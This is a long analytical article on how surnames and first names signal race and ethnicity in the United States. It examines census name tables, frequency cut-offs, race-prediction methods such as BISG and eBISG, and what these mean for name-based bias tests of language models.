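Surnames can also fail to reflect ancestry when people marry or are adopted. Most American women who marry men take their husband's surname, so a woman born Grace Kim may become Grace Murphy, and a White woman may become a Nakamura. A surname is therefore probably a somewhat poorer guide to a woman's own ancestry than to a man's. Similarly, a child born in Korea and adopted by a White American family usually gets that family's surname. Marriages and adoptions of this kind probably account for part of the 11 percent of the Asian cluster that is White. Another 6 percent falls outside the table's four racial and ethnic categories and presumably consists largely of people who reported more than one race.

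Surnames in the United States rarely indicate gender. Some families of Russian or Czech origin keep a feminine ending, as in "Ivanova", but "Garcia" or "Yu" could belong to a man or a woman. A test that uses surnames alone therefore cannot find a bias that affects Asian women but not Asian men. The tester has to add a first name, a title or a pronoun.

### Why Black Americans stand out more by first name

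The highest Black share in any surname cluster was 34 percent, in the cluster around Gaines and Derouen, compared with 48 percent among the first-name clusters in word2vec. This difference is the reverse of the Asian one, but it is weak evidence on its own because it rests on a single first-name cluster, and GloVe had no similar cluster.

Individual names give better evidence. An and colleagues found enough Black first names for their experiment at a threshold of 90 percent. Even Washington, an unusually distinctive surname, would have fallen just short of that. For Asian first names, they had to use a threshold of 70 percent, whereas The Washington Times reports that more than 96 percent of Americans with the surname Zhang identify as Asian or Pacific Islander.

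The surnames of Black and White Americans overlap because of slavery. Slaveholders mostly recorded the people they held by first name only. Many enslaved people used surnames among themselves, and after emancipation freed people registered surnames with employers, churches and officials. Some were the names of former owners and others were the names of different local families, but most were English, Scottish or Irish names that White Southerners also had. Because children inherit surnames, this overlap has lasted for a century and a half, as has the difference between Japanese surnames such as Nakamura and Irish ones such as Murphy.

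First names could change much faster than surnames. From the 1960s, during the civil rights and Black Power movements, a growing number of Black parents chose names that few White parents used, including Arabic and African names and newly coined ones such as Lakisha. The two first-name clusters with large Black shares have average birth years of 1978 and 1984, which fits this history, although most of the other clusters have averages in the same decades. These choices made Black first names more distinctive, while many Asian American parents chose names that were already common.

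The pattern differs for recent Black immigrants, whose surnames originated outside American slavery. A Ghanaian name such as Mensah is easy to distinguish from Gaines or Rodgers, and the algorithm put it in a different cluster. A tester who selects "Black surnames" by distinctiveness will probably include many African and Caribbean names and omit names such as Williams and Johnson, which far more Black Americans have.

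### How many surnames does it take to cover a group?

A quarter of Hispanic Americans share 35 surnames, while it takes 334 to cover a quarter of White Americans. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the Census Bureau's names project, says the Hispanic number is lower because the most common Hispanic surnames all come from Spanish. White Americans' surnames come from many languages, as the clusters around Romano, Murphy and Gauthier illustrate, so each belongs to a smaller part of the group.

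Surnames distinguish Asian Americans better than Black Americans because Asian Americans' surnames are less common in other groups. Few people who aren't Asian are named Zhang or Nguyen, while many White people are named Williams or Johnson. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since covering a quarter of each group takes nearly the same number of surnames (45 for Asian Americans and 50 for Black Americans). A list of 50 surnames could cover a quarter of Black Americans and still give a model almost no reason to associate them with Black people.

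Concentration also explains why the Asian cluster is so small. Its 398 surnames are 2 percent of the list, but Asian Americans were about 6 percent of the population in 2020. The algorithm counts every surname once, whether a thousand people have it or several hundred thousand, so a group whose members share relatively few surnames makes up a smaller share of the list than of the population. Some Asian Americans are also in other clusters, such as Indian Americans named Lal and Filipino Americans with Spanish surnames.

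These proportions are changing quickly. Among the 1,000 most common surnames, 14 of the 15 that grew fastest between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. Zhang grew fastest of these, by 74 percent, from about 70,000 bearers to 122,000. The exception was Ali, which Comenetz describes as common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. A tester who uses the 2010 table will underestimate how many Americans have such names.

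### Combining a first name and a surname

Since the two parts of a name provide different information, analysts who estimate the race of real people try to use both. BIFSG, the method introduced earlier, does this with Bayes' theorem. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give its full formula, which also includes the place where a person lives. Without the place, the probability that someone with first name f and surname s belongs to group r is:

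$$P(r \mid f, s) = \frac{P(r \mid f)\,P(r \mid s)\,/\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid f)\,P(r' \mid s)\,/\,P(r')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by P(r), the group's share of the population, prevents double counting. The figures for the first name and the surname each reflect the group's size, so their product includes it twice.

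Take an invented case in which 6 percent of the population is Asian, along with 10 percent of the people who have a certain first name and 40 percent of those who have a certain surname. To keep the sum short, everyone else can count as one group:

$$\text{Asian: } \frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.06} \approx 0.667 \qquad \text{not Asian: } \frac{0.90 \times 0.60}{0.94} \approx 0.574$$

The probability that the person is Asian is 0.667/(0.667 + 0.574), or about 54 percent. This is higher than both 10 and 40 percent because the first name raises the estimate based on the surname. Ten percent of people with that first name are Asian, compared with 6 percent of the population, so the first name is weak evidence that the person is Asian. If only 2 percent of people with that first name were Asian, it would be evidence that the person is not Asian, and the estimate would fall to about 18 percent.

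The formula assumes conditional independence, meaning that surname, first name and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race. This is rarely quite true, because each racial category combines groups with different customs. Suppose the surname in the example is typically Korean, and Asian Americans who have it choose the first name twice as often as Asian Americans in general. The Asian term then doubles to 1.333, and the correct probability is about 70 percent rather than 54. Dasanaike and Imai make the same point about place, noting that Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans often have different surnames and live in different areas, although the method treats them as one group.

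Voter files contain full names, so they can show how serious the problem is for first names, which the census tables cannot. Dasanaike and Imai joined each voter's first, middle and last names into one string, used a language model to turn it into a vector, and trained a neural network to predict race from the vector. The network can learn that the same first name predicts different races depending on the surname. They trained it on voter files from four southern states and tested it on voters in Florida and North Carolina whose surnames were too rare for the census table. It was more accurate than both BIFSG and a version that handled first names and surnames separately, with the largest gains for Hispanic and Asian voters.

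The improvement is consistent with the independence assumption noticeably reducing accuracy, but does not prove it. The full-name model also used middle names and learned from voter files, while the simpler versions did neither, and these differences could explain some of the improvement.

### The surname Lee

Some surnames identify a group less reliably than they seem to. Chasalow and colleagues asked a large language model for a list of Asian surnames, and the list included Lee. But most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. Lee is an old English surname as well as a romanized Chinese and Korean one, and Florida has many more White and Black residents than Asian ones.

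A list maker can easily confuse how common a surname is within a group with how distinctive it is of that group. Lee is common among Asian Americans, but guessing the race of a particular Mr. Lee requires knowing what share of people named Lee belong to each group. Chasalow and colleagues found that a model trained on lists of common surnames gives misleading probabilities for this reason. It learns which names resemble those on the Asian list, but the list doesn't include any information about how small the group is.

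For such a name, the estimate depends heavily on where the bearer lives. In the invented example above, 40 percent of the surname's bearers were Asian in a country that was 6 percent Asian. BISG would put the chance that a bearer is Asian at about 24 percent in a county that is 3 percent Asian, and at about 82 percent in a neighborhood that is 30 percent Asian. Both estimates depend on the assumption that White people named Lee are spread across the country like other White people. If they are more concentrated in the South, as seems likely, the estimate for a southern county is still too high.

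Assigning every Lee to the likeliest group can distort estimates of each group's size. When Chasalow and colleagues used BISG to assign every Florida voter this way, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Forced assignment also understates inequality. For two groups in one place, Chasalow and colleagues prove that the measured gap shrinks in proportion to the errors. If 20 percent of the people assigned to one group and 10 percent of those assigned to the other are misassigned, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. The proof assumes that people of the same race in the same place are treated the same whatever their names are. That assumption fails when a lender or model reacts to the name itself, which is what name-based probing tests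 for.

When a probe uses the surname Lee to signal an Asian person, it is hard to know whether the model under test will make that association. Listing Lee among Asian surnames shows only that the model can get from the group to the name. Given a résumé from Robert Lee of Tallahassee, it may well associate him with another group. A first name such as Min-jun would remove most of the doubt, but the test would then no longer represent the many Asian Americans named Robert, Kevin or Grace.

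### What do language models make of a surname alone?

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared surnames with explicit labels in five open-weight language models. They asked each model to describe itself in the role of a person, identified in some prompts as "a Hispanic woman" and in others as "Ms. Garcia". They used ten surnames for each of five racial or ethnic groups. They signaled gender with titles and pronouns instead of first names, because first names can misgender people and leave out those who are neither men nor women.

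To look for stereotypes, the researchers counted "marked words", words a model used significantly more often for one group than for a reference group (White people for race, men for gender). The models often described Black people with words such as "resilience" and "strength", and several non-White groups with "heritage". With surnames instead of explicit labels, all five models produced fewer marked words, and the descriptions within each group were generally more varied.

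The starkest difference was in the language of the answers. All the prompts were in English, but the models sometimes answered in another language when the prompt described a Hispanic person. With one phrasing, OLMo-2 32B did so in 98.8 percent of its self-descriptions when the prompt stated the ethnicity, but in none when the prompt gave a surname instead.

Lutz and colleagues recommend names, with some reservations, as a promising way to reduce stereotyping. For someone testing a model for bias, the same result is ambiguous. It would be good news if the models stereotype less when the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity, but not if "Ms. Garcia" is just a weaker signal of Hispanic ethnicity to them than "a Hispanic woman".

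Another part of the study gives slight evidence that a surname signals a person's group more weakly than an explicit label does. Lutz and colleagues had the models answer opinion-survey questions in the role of each group and compared the answers with those of real Americans. For the model that came closest, the average distance was 0.12 when a short interview about the person's background stated race and gender, and 0.14 when it gave only a title and surname. Random answers would have scored 0.25. If the model had inferred the group from the surname with full confidence, the two figures should have been about equal. The gap is small, though, and explicit labels may affect survey answers in other ways.

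The models also associated some surnames with groups that the researchers did not intend. One reply described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". The name was on the list of Black surnames, which was based on US census data, and Americans who have it are mostly of Haitian descent. It probably made the list because it is so distinctive, unlike Williams or Johnson. But a name that strongly indicates race within the United States may suggest a nationality to a model trained on text from all over the world. If that model treats Mr. Jeanbaptiste differently from Mr. Murphy, the difference may come from its associations with the French.

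## Who is left out when rare names are dropped?

Every name discussed so far was common enough to be on a published list. Tens of millions of Americans have a first name or surname that isn't, so a tester who works from the lists can't use those names. Researchers then apply their own cut-offs. In the 2019 study by Swinger and colleagues, first names from the Social Security files and surnames from the census each had to pass four filters before they could be in a cluster.

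| Filter | What a name needs | Main reason | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security files (first names) | 5 births in a year | Privacy | Almost all births on record |
| Census tables (surnames, and first names for 2020) | 100 bearers | Privacy | 90.2% of the population by surname and 91.1% by first name in 2020 |
| The researchers' own cut-off | 1,000 births or bearers | Privacy | Over 99% of the first-name data, but only about 77% of people by surname |
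| The embedding's vocabulary | A vector | Without one there is nothing to compare | Depends on the embedding |
| Cleaning | A place among the 80% of names that look most like names | Removes names with other meanings | 80% of the names left |

### How each filter works

The Social Security Administration withholds names with fewer than five occurrences to protect privacy, according to its *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*. The rule applies to each year of birth separately, so a name given to four girls every year from 1938 to 2017 would have 320 bearers and never appear in the national files. Testers who use the agency's web forms instead of its downloadable files see only the 1,000 most popular names for each sex, a limit the agency set to reduce the load on its servers. Those names covered about 76 percent of boys and 67 percent of girls born in 2025.

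The Social Security Administration treats every spelling as a separate name. Its *Background information for popular names* gives Caitlin, Kaitlyn, Katelynn and four other spellings as an example. If seven spellings had 60 bearers each, all would miss a cut-off of 100, although 420 people would share more or less the same name. This probably matters most for names from Arabic, Chinese and other languages that families spell in several ways in English.

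The Census Bureau leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, partly to protect confidentiality, as federal law requires. Word and colleagues acknowledge that this cut-off removes data on millions of names. In 2000 the Bureau found about 6.2 million different surnames and published 151,671 of them. For 2020, Newsday reported 7.8 million different surnames, of which the Bureau published about 2 percent.

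Many of the unpublished strings are not real surnames. About 4 million of those from 2000 belonged to one person each, and Word and colleagues think a large number were whole names written in a single box. The Bureau corrected some errors by comparing people who lived together, so a Snith in a household of Smiths became a Smith. It changed about 6.7 million surname entries this way, always from the rarer spelling to the more common one. The rule would presumably also have given an Ivanov and an Ivanova at the same address the same surname, although both names are genuine.

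Swinger and colleagues raised the minimum to 1,000 bearers per name because they planned to print names alongside offensive stereotypes and did not want to identify anyone. This cut-off removed less than 1 percent of the first-name data. But applied to surnames in the 2000 census, it would leave out almost a quarter of the people whose names the Census Bureau could use, including more than 35 million whose surnames had between 100 and 999 bearers.

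The next filter depends on how often people write a name, not on how many people have it. An embedding has vectors only for words that appeared often enough in its training text. A surname with 2,000 bearers who are seldom in the news may have no vector, while a rare surname with one famous bearer probably has one. Later language models can handle any name because they split rare words into pieces, but this causes other problems.

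The last filter removed about 1,600 first names and 4,900 surnames from the word2vec lists, judging by the numbers that remained. Caliskan and colleagues had used a simpler rule than the later classifier, dropping the 20 percent of names with the lowest average similarity to the other names. Both methods remove a fifth of any list, regardless of how many of its names are ambiguous. Park, a common Korean surname that is also an English word, is an obvious candidate for removal. The older rule also compares each name with the rest of the list, so if most of the names are White, a small group's names may score low because newspapers use them in different contexts.

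### Noise in the 2020 tables

Even when a surname is on the census list, the figures for small groups among its bearers may be missing or inexact. In the 2000 file, the Census Bureau withheld every count from 1 to 4, so if three of a surname's 120 bearers were American Indian, the file didn't show them. The Bureau's *Decennial Census Surname Files (2010, 2000)* describes similar suppression of the race percentages in both censuses.

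The Census Bureau later concluded that its older methods were too weak. According to its *Disclosure Avoidance*, the 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, and the main publications alone held about 25 numbers for every person counted. Someone with enough computing power can combine that many numbers to reconstruct individual records.

For 2020 the Bureau therefore added noise, changing each statistic by a small random amount drawn from a distribution centered on zero, in which large changes are possible but unlikely. The Census Bureau's *Postprocessing, Consistency, and the Challenges of Negative Numbers* describes this for the 2020 census as a whole. Such noise can turn a true count of 2 into −1. The name tables evidently went through something similar, because the Bureau offers research versions that still contain negative numbers of people.

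The noise hardly matters for common names. An error of five people changes the distinctiveness of a name with 10,000 bearers by 0.05 percentage points. The same error changes the distinctiveness of a name with 100 bearers by 5 points, which could be enough to put the name on a tester's list or keep it off.

The research versions are the better choice for adding up small counts. In a simplified example, 1,000 surnames have no American Indian bearers and the noise is always +5 or −5. With the negative numbers left in, the errors roughly cancel and the total is close to zero. Replacing the negative numbers with zeros leaves about 500 surnames showing five people each, so the total is about 2,500 when it should be zero. Suppression causes the opposite error by hiding small groups that exist.

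### How can a list cover 90 percent of people and miss a whole group?

Overall coverage is an average of the coverage of every group, weighted by size:

$$\text{overall coverage} = \sum_{g} (\text{group } g\text{'s share of the population}) \times (\text{coverage of group } g)$$

A group that makes up 1 percent of the population can lose all of its names, and overall coverage falls by only one point.

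Imagine a country of 10 million people with two minorities of 100,000 each, the Northerners and the Islanders. The Northerners have 200 surnames, each shared by 500 people, while the Islanders have 2,000 surnames, each shared by 50. Everyone else has a surname shared by many thousands of people.

| Cut-off | Northerners covered | Islanders covered | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
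| 100 bearers | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| 1,000 bearers | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The two minorities are the same size, but a cut-off of 100 removes only the Islanders, because they have more surnames and so fewer people share each one. A cut-off of 1,000 removes both minorities, yet a tester could still accurately report 98 percent coverage.

Real surnames are never spread this evenly within a group. A few are common and most are rare, so a cut-off usually keeps the group's most common names and removes the rest. But the Chuukese people of Micronesia are close to the Islanders. They traditionally give every child a unique name, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) mention in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, so even a minimum of two bearers would leave out everyone named that way.

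A group's size matters as well as the variety of its surnames, because the cut-offs are absolute numbers. There were about 190 million non-Hispanic White Americans in 2020, so a surname that only one in 1.9 million of them has would still reach 100 bearers. In a group of one million, a surname reaches 100 bearers only if at least one in 10,000 members has it. White Americans can therefore have such varied surnames and still be mostly covered.

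### Whose names are missing from the 2020 tables?

The 2020 surname table leaves out roughly 13 percent of Hispanic Americans, compared with about 9 percent of everyone else. Dasanaike and Imai found that the people on the 2020 tables closely resemble the whole population. For example, 18.0 percent of the people with listed surnames are Hispanic, compared with 18.7 percent of all Americans. But 18 percent of the 299 million people with listed surnames is about 53.8 million, while the census counted about 62 million Hispanic people.

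Some of the missing people may have common surnames, because the coverage figures are shares of the whole population, including people whose census forms had no usable name (about 4 percent in 2000). This also makes it hard to compare censuses. Word and colleagues put coverage in 2000 at 89.8 percent of people with usable names, which is about 86 percent of the whole population.

To see who is missing, Dasanaike and Imai checked the names of two million registered voters, a million each from Florida and North Carolina. Of these, 1,753,274 had a surname on the census list and 246,721 did not. The researchers give the racial make-up of each set of voters, but the share of each group that is unlisted takes some arithmetic. Black voters with unlisted first names were 2.5 percent of the voters with listed surnames and 2.4 percent of those with unlisted surnames. Black voters altogether were 18.4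 and 10.9 percent. The share of Black voters whose first names are unlisted is therefore:

$$\frac{0.025 \times 1{,}753{,}274 + 0.024 \times 246{,}721}{0.184 \times 1{,}753{,}274 + 0.109 \times 246{,}721} \approx \frac{49{,}800}{349{,}500} \approx 14\%$$

The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

| Voters | First name unlisted | Surname unlisted | At least one of the two unlisted |
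|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| Black | 14% | 8% | 20% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 30% | 34% |
| Asian | 21% | 19% | 34% |

The Asian figure for first names is based on small, rounded percentages and could be about two points too high or too low, but the differences between groups are still large. The first-name table covers about 95 percent of these voters overall, but a Black voter is almost nine times as likely as a White voter to be missing from it.

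Black voters are also the group least likely to have an unlisted surname. Both results fit the history of Black American names. Surnames that Black and White families share easily reach 100 bearers, while a newly coined first name starts out rare. One voter in the sample was called Dyquavius, a name that hardly any American would take for a White man's. Rare, newly coined names like this are among the clearest cues to race, and a frequency threshold removes them first.

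### Checking the Hispanic figure

The figure of 30 percent for Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames comes from the pooled table, but the text of the same paper gives 10 to 12 percent. The text's figures for Asian voters (16 to 18 percent) and White voters (6 to 11 percent) are close to what the table implies, so the large discrepancy is limited to Hispanic voters.

A breakdown by state in the appendix supports the table. Hispanic voters are about 36 percent of Florida voters with unlisted surnames, but 17 percent of those with listed ones. If as few as 12 percent of Florida's Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, only about 6 percent of all Florida voters would have them. North Carolina's overall share would then have to be nearly 19 percent to produce the combined total, and more than half of its Hispanic voters would have unlisted surnames. The North Carolina columns also contain an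 error, since they add up to about 103 and 109 percent, but correcting it would not make the 12 percent figure fit. About 30 percent is a better estimate of the share of Hispanic voters in the two states who have unlisted surnames.

The share of Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames is still surprising, because Hispanic Americans are concentrated in fewer surnames than any other large group and the national shortfall is only about 13 percent. Double surnames probably explain much of the difference. Many Hispanic people use their father's surname followed by their mother's. The paper's three examples of Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames are Martinez-Vega, Reyes-Vidales and Jaimes-Ayala. Martinez is one of the most common surnames in the country, but few people are named Martinez-Vega. In 2000 the Census Bureau removed hyphens and spaces, so Lopez-Garcia became Lopezgarcia and counted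 as a single surname. If people give both surnames when they register to vote but only one on a census form, more of them will be unlisted in the voter files than in the census.

Many of these voters therefore have surnames that are rare only as combinations. An analyst could look up Martinez and Vega separately and be fairly sure that the voter is Hispanic. Looking up each half would also work for some married people and their children, but for the Black voters in the examples, such as Kennedy-Wall and Johnson-Cates, neither half would be strong evidence of race.

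The three Asian examples have surnames of one or two letters, such as "H" and "Va". In 2000 the Census Bureau discarded one-letter surnames, which would exclude Korean Americans who spell their surname "O".

### Predicting a rare name's group from similar names

When a surname isn't on the list, the usual version of BISG substitutes the racial make-up of the whole country. With r for race, g for place and s for surname, the surname then drops out of the formula:

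$$P(r \mid g, s) \;\propto\; \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(r \mid s)}{P(r)} \;=\; \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(r)}{P(r)} \;=\; P(r \mid g)$$

Within a neighborhood, everyone with an unlisted surname gets the same estimate. If the neighborhood is 10 percent Hispanic, the method gives a woman called Yessenia Reyes-Vidales a 10 percent chance of being Hispanic, although almost anyone reading her name could make a better estimate. Dasanaike and Imai found that for Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames, this method was hardly better than guessing from the group's overall share.

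Their remedy, eBISG (the "e" stands for "embedding"), estimates the missing figure from names on the list. E5-Large, an open multilingual model, turns each surname into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Unlike word2vec, it can do this for strings absent from its training data. Names with similar spellings or linguistic roots get similar vectors. A neural network is then trained on the listed surnames to predict racial make-up from these vectors. For an unlisted surname, it predicts the shares of six racial categories, which replace the national average in the BISG formula. People with listed surnames keep their census figures.

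The researchers built three versions. One uses only surnames, and another adds a separate network for first names. The third is the full-name network described earlier, which was trained on data from two million voters in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. It gave Yessenia Reyes-Vidales a 92.7 percent chance of being Hispanic before taking her neighborhood into account.

One way to measure accuracy is to compare each group's estimated share of a neighborhood's voters with its true share. The table gives the average error in percentage points for voters with unlisted surnames only.

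| Group | NC: place only | NC: surname network | NC: full-name network | FL: place only | FL: surname network | FL: full-name network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.7 | 11.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| Black | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Hispanic | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Asian | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

The surname network alone brought a modest improvement, and the full-name network cut most of the errors by a third to three quarters. But the error for Black voters in Florida fell by only about one point, and for American Indians the full-name network was no better than place alone. Hispanic voters saw a smaller gain in Florida than in North Carolina, which Dasanaike and Imai attribute to the training states having far fewer Hispanic voters than Florida. They also expect smaller gains outside the South.

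The most useful part of the name depends on the group. For Hispanic voters, the surname network did better than looking up the first name in the census table. For Black and Asian voters, adding the first-name network improved results substantially over using surnames alone.

The full-name network also removed most of an error pattern linked to income. Estimates based on place were least accurate for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest neighborhoods and for White voters in the poorest, as one would expect if the estimates rely on people resembling their neighbors. A lending study that used them would tend to misclassify well-off minority applicants, who may be the most important to identify.

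The benefit is much smaller across all voters, because most have listed surnames and their figures did not change. For Hispanic voters in North Carolina, the average error fell from 4.5 to 4.0 points.

The surname network learns only from surnames on the list. If none of the Islanders' 2,000 surnames had at least 100 bearers, the network would have no Islander surnames to learn from and would match each one to whichever listed surnames it resembled. This problem affects the full-name network less because voter files have no minimum number of bearers, though a small group would still supply few examples.

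A tester could use the same predictions to find rare names that very probably belong to a group and add them to a probe, although the model under test may not associate those names with that group.

### Counting names or counting people

After filtering the names, a tester still has to decide how much each one counts. The tester can count every name once or weight each name by its number of bearers, which is equivalent to drawing people at random and using their names.

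The choice matters because most people share a small fraction of the names. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry, in which names with more than 100 bearers covered 91 percent of the people but made up only 2.93 percent of the names. They advise researchers to be clear about whether they are studying names or people.

Swinger and colleagues counted each name once, which made their list more female than the population. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, covering a quarter of American women takes nearly three times as many first names as covering a quarter of men. Women therefore supply more of the names, although they are about half of the people.

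Weighting by bearers restored the balance between the sexes, but it also made the all-Michael cluster possible. K-means places centers to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center. Suppose a list has four million Michaels and 100 rare names with 1,000 bearers each. Counting each name once makes Michael one of 101 points, while counting each person makes Michaels about 98 percent of the points, all in the same place. Putting a center there reduces the distance for four million points to zero, and few other positions could reduce the total as much. The rare names then share the remaining centers, and a small ethnic group has little chance of getting its own.

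Counting each name once is better for finding groups, but it can mislead testers about how much a bias matters. In a hypothetical minority of 99,000 people, 90,000 share one surname and the other 9,000 have 90 rarer surnames, with 100 bearers each. A hiring model scores applicants with the common surname fairly but those with any of the rarer ones 10 points too low. The average penalty is 9.9 points across the 91 surnames but 0.9 points across the 99,000 people. A tester who reports only one of these averages should say whether it describes a typical surname or a typical member of the group.

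A cut-off of 1,000 bearers would leave only the common surname in the test. Both methods would then measure a penalty of zero, and no weighting of the remaining names could reveal the 9,000 people the model marks down.

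## Which minorities stay hidden even when their names are listed?

A surname can pass every frequency cut-off without helping a tester identify a minority. Haddad and Santos are both common enough for the census list, but testers can't use the list to pick out names for Arab Americans or Filipino Americans. The census name tables have no column for Arab Americans, so most people named Haddad appear in them as White. Filipino Americans belong in the Asian column, but they share surnames such as Santos with a much larger Hispanic population.

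The Census Bureau's surname data has no column for Arabs, so testers can't use it to identify Arab surnames. The model may still associate Haddad with Arabs because it learned from other text. Names shared with other groups can hide a group from the model too. For example, the name Maria Santos on a résumé is weak evidence that the applicant is Filipino.

### Groups without a column

Federal surveys have no "Middle Eastern or North African" box, and the Census Bureau classifies people who write in Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian as White. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian (2026) reports Pew Research Center estimates for 2024 of 3.1 million people based on reported ancestry alone, and 5.2 million when birthplace, language, family relationships and race are also used.

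That is roughly 1.6 to 2.7 percent of the number of non-Hispanic White Americans. If a model scored every Middle Eastern name 10 points too low, the average for a random sample of "White" names would fall by only 0.16 to 0.27 points. A tester who used just the most common White surnames would see no change. Health researchers have had the same problem with real records. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (2026) cites Scottish data in which poor recording of ethnicity masked a 68 percent higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

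Language models recognize Middle Eastern names as a group. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked three models to guess the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters and offered "Middle Eastern" as one of the answers. Depending on the model, 1.1 to 2.5 percent of the answers fell outside the four groups the researchers could score, and most of these were "Middle Eastern". The researchers had to discard them or count them as White.

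The first case may change because the federal government added a Middle Eastern or North African category to its standards for race data in 2024, with a deadline of March 2029. The Trump administration has since delayed the rollout twice, according to Meguerditchian. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restrictions on demographic questions, on the grounds that the count "should be colorblind". The ACLU (2026), which opposes the proposed rule, says it would bar questions about race, ethnicity or sexual orientation from the 2030 census. The comment period closed on November 2, and the Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026).

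If the new category is kept, a table based on the 2030 census could show what share of people with each surname are Middle Eastern or North African. Testers would probably have to wait until well into the 2030s for it, since the 2020 tables took six years to appear. If the Bureau drops its race questions, the 2030 census will produce no tables of names by race for any group, and the 2020 tables will slowly go out of date.

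In 2020 the Census Bureau added space for people to write in their origins under "White" and "Black", and it has published population counts for 104 White groups, 62 Black groups and 1,187 American Indian and Alaska Native tribes and villages, along with a regional total for the Middle East and North Africa. The name tables include none of this detail. The Bureau could in principle link names to these answers, but many of the counts would be so small that the noise added to protect privacy could obscure them.

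The name tables have a single column for Black Americans, which combines descendants of enslaved Americans with recent immigrants, so Washington and Mensah both count as Black surnames. In 2020, about 22.1 million people gave "African American" as their only detailed answer, while others wrote Congolese or Grenadian. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring model scores Ghanaian surnames 5 points above White ones and surnames such as Washington 5 points below. A list with equal numbers of each would show no average difference between Black and White applicants, because the two biases would cancel out.

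US records don't include caste. Gautam and colleagues note that South Indian naming conventions often indicate it, and some surnames elsewhere in India do too. Sharma is typically a Brahmin name. The detailed 2020 count treats the 4.4 million people who answered only "Asian Indian" as one group, and the surname table merges them with Chinese and Japanese Americans. A tester would need Indian sources and someone who knows the region, because the same surname can belong to different castes in different states and some families have dropped caste surnames in protest. A model trained on enough Indian text may still have learned to associate surnames with castes.

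### Groups that share their names

In 1849 the Spanish colonial government ordered Filipinos to take surnames from an official catalogue, and many of those surnames were Spanish. Hispanic Americans were 18.7 percent of the US population in 2020, and Filipino Americans were roughly 1 percent. A surname would therefore have to be about 19 times as common among Filipino Americans as among Hispanic Americans for someone with that name to be equally likely to belong to either group, and few Spanish surnames can reach that ratio.

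A bias against Filipino Americans could thus go unnoticed, or a tester could mistake a reaction to a Filipino applicant's surname for bias about Hispanic people. First names often don't help, because Filipino parents also choose Spanish and English ones. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* (2023) describes what may be a related failure in NamSor, a commercial tool. It identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly but did not recognize names from some countries at all, mainly those in Latin America. People in Spain and about twenty other countries share the same Spanish names, which makes it hard to tell which country a name comes from.

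American Indians with English surnames are also hard to identify by surname. Lowery and Hunt are among the most distinctively American Indian of the common surnames, yet most people with those names belong to other groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of decision, from loans to work visas. It used the 25 most common census surnames for each group of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. For Native Americans it used a baby-name website instead, because their most common surnames overlapped so much with those of other groups.

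They then asked people which race most others would associate with the resulting full names.

| Intended group | Raters' answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Asian | 100% |
| White | 100% |
| Hispanic | 87% |
| Native American | 75% |
| Black | 58% |

The website's Native American names worked fairly well as cues, but they limited the test to Native Americans whose surnames sound Native American to other people. It left out anyone named Hunt, however common that surname is in the group. The Black names, by contrast, came from the most common surnames, but raters could not tell which group combinations such as Jada Williams and Naomi Green belonged to. Claude 2 slightly favored applicants with names from every non-White group except the Black one, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that weak name cues may partly explain the exception.

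Multiracial people have their own column in the census name tables, but it is of little use to a tester because hardly any surname is typical of people whose parents come from different groups. For example, a child of a Korean American mother and a White father named Murphy usually gets the surname Murphy.

Pipal and colleagues' comparison of name-based tools included 2,000 voters who had described themselves as American Indian, multiracial or "other", but none of the tools could return any of those answers. When a tool that looked up surnames in census data assigned these voters a label, the label was "White" 71 percent of the time. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing health datasets misclassified over 80 percent of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets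 drew on several methods, however, so guesses from names account for only some of the errors.

Names carry even less information about disability or sexual orientation. Parents normally choose a name before they can know either, and neither passes down a family line as a surname does. A better list of names would not help a tester who wants to know whether a model treats disabled applicants differently, so the tester has to mention the disability.

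### What 19,924 scholars said about themselves

The best evidence on how often names mislead comes from people who stated their own identities. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles and compared the answers with the guesses of widely used software. They had wanted to study authors' sexuality, disability and class background, which no software could guess, so they had to ask. Their summary, *What's in a Name? The Perils of Using Name-Based Recognition Software*, says they expected the check on names to fill a paragraph in an appendix. (The 2019 study of biographies with a similar title is a different work.)

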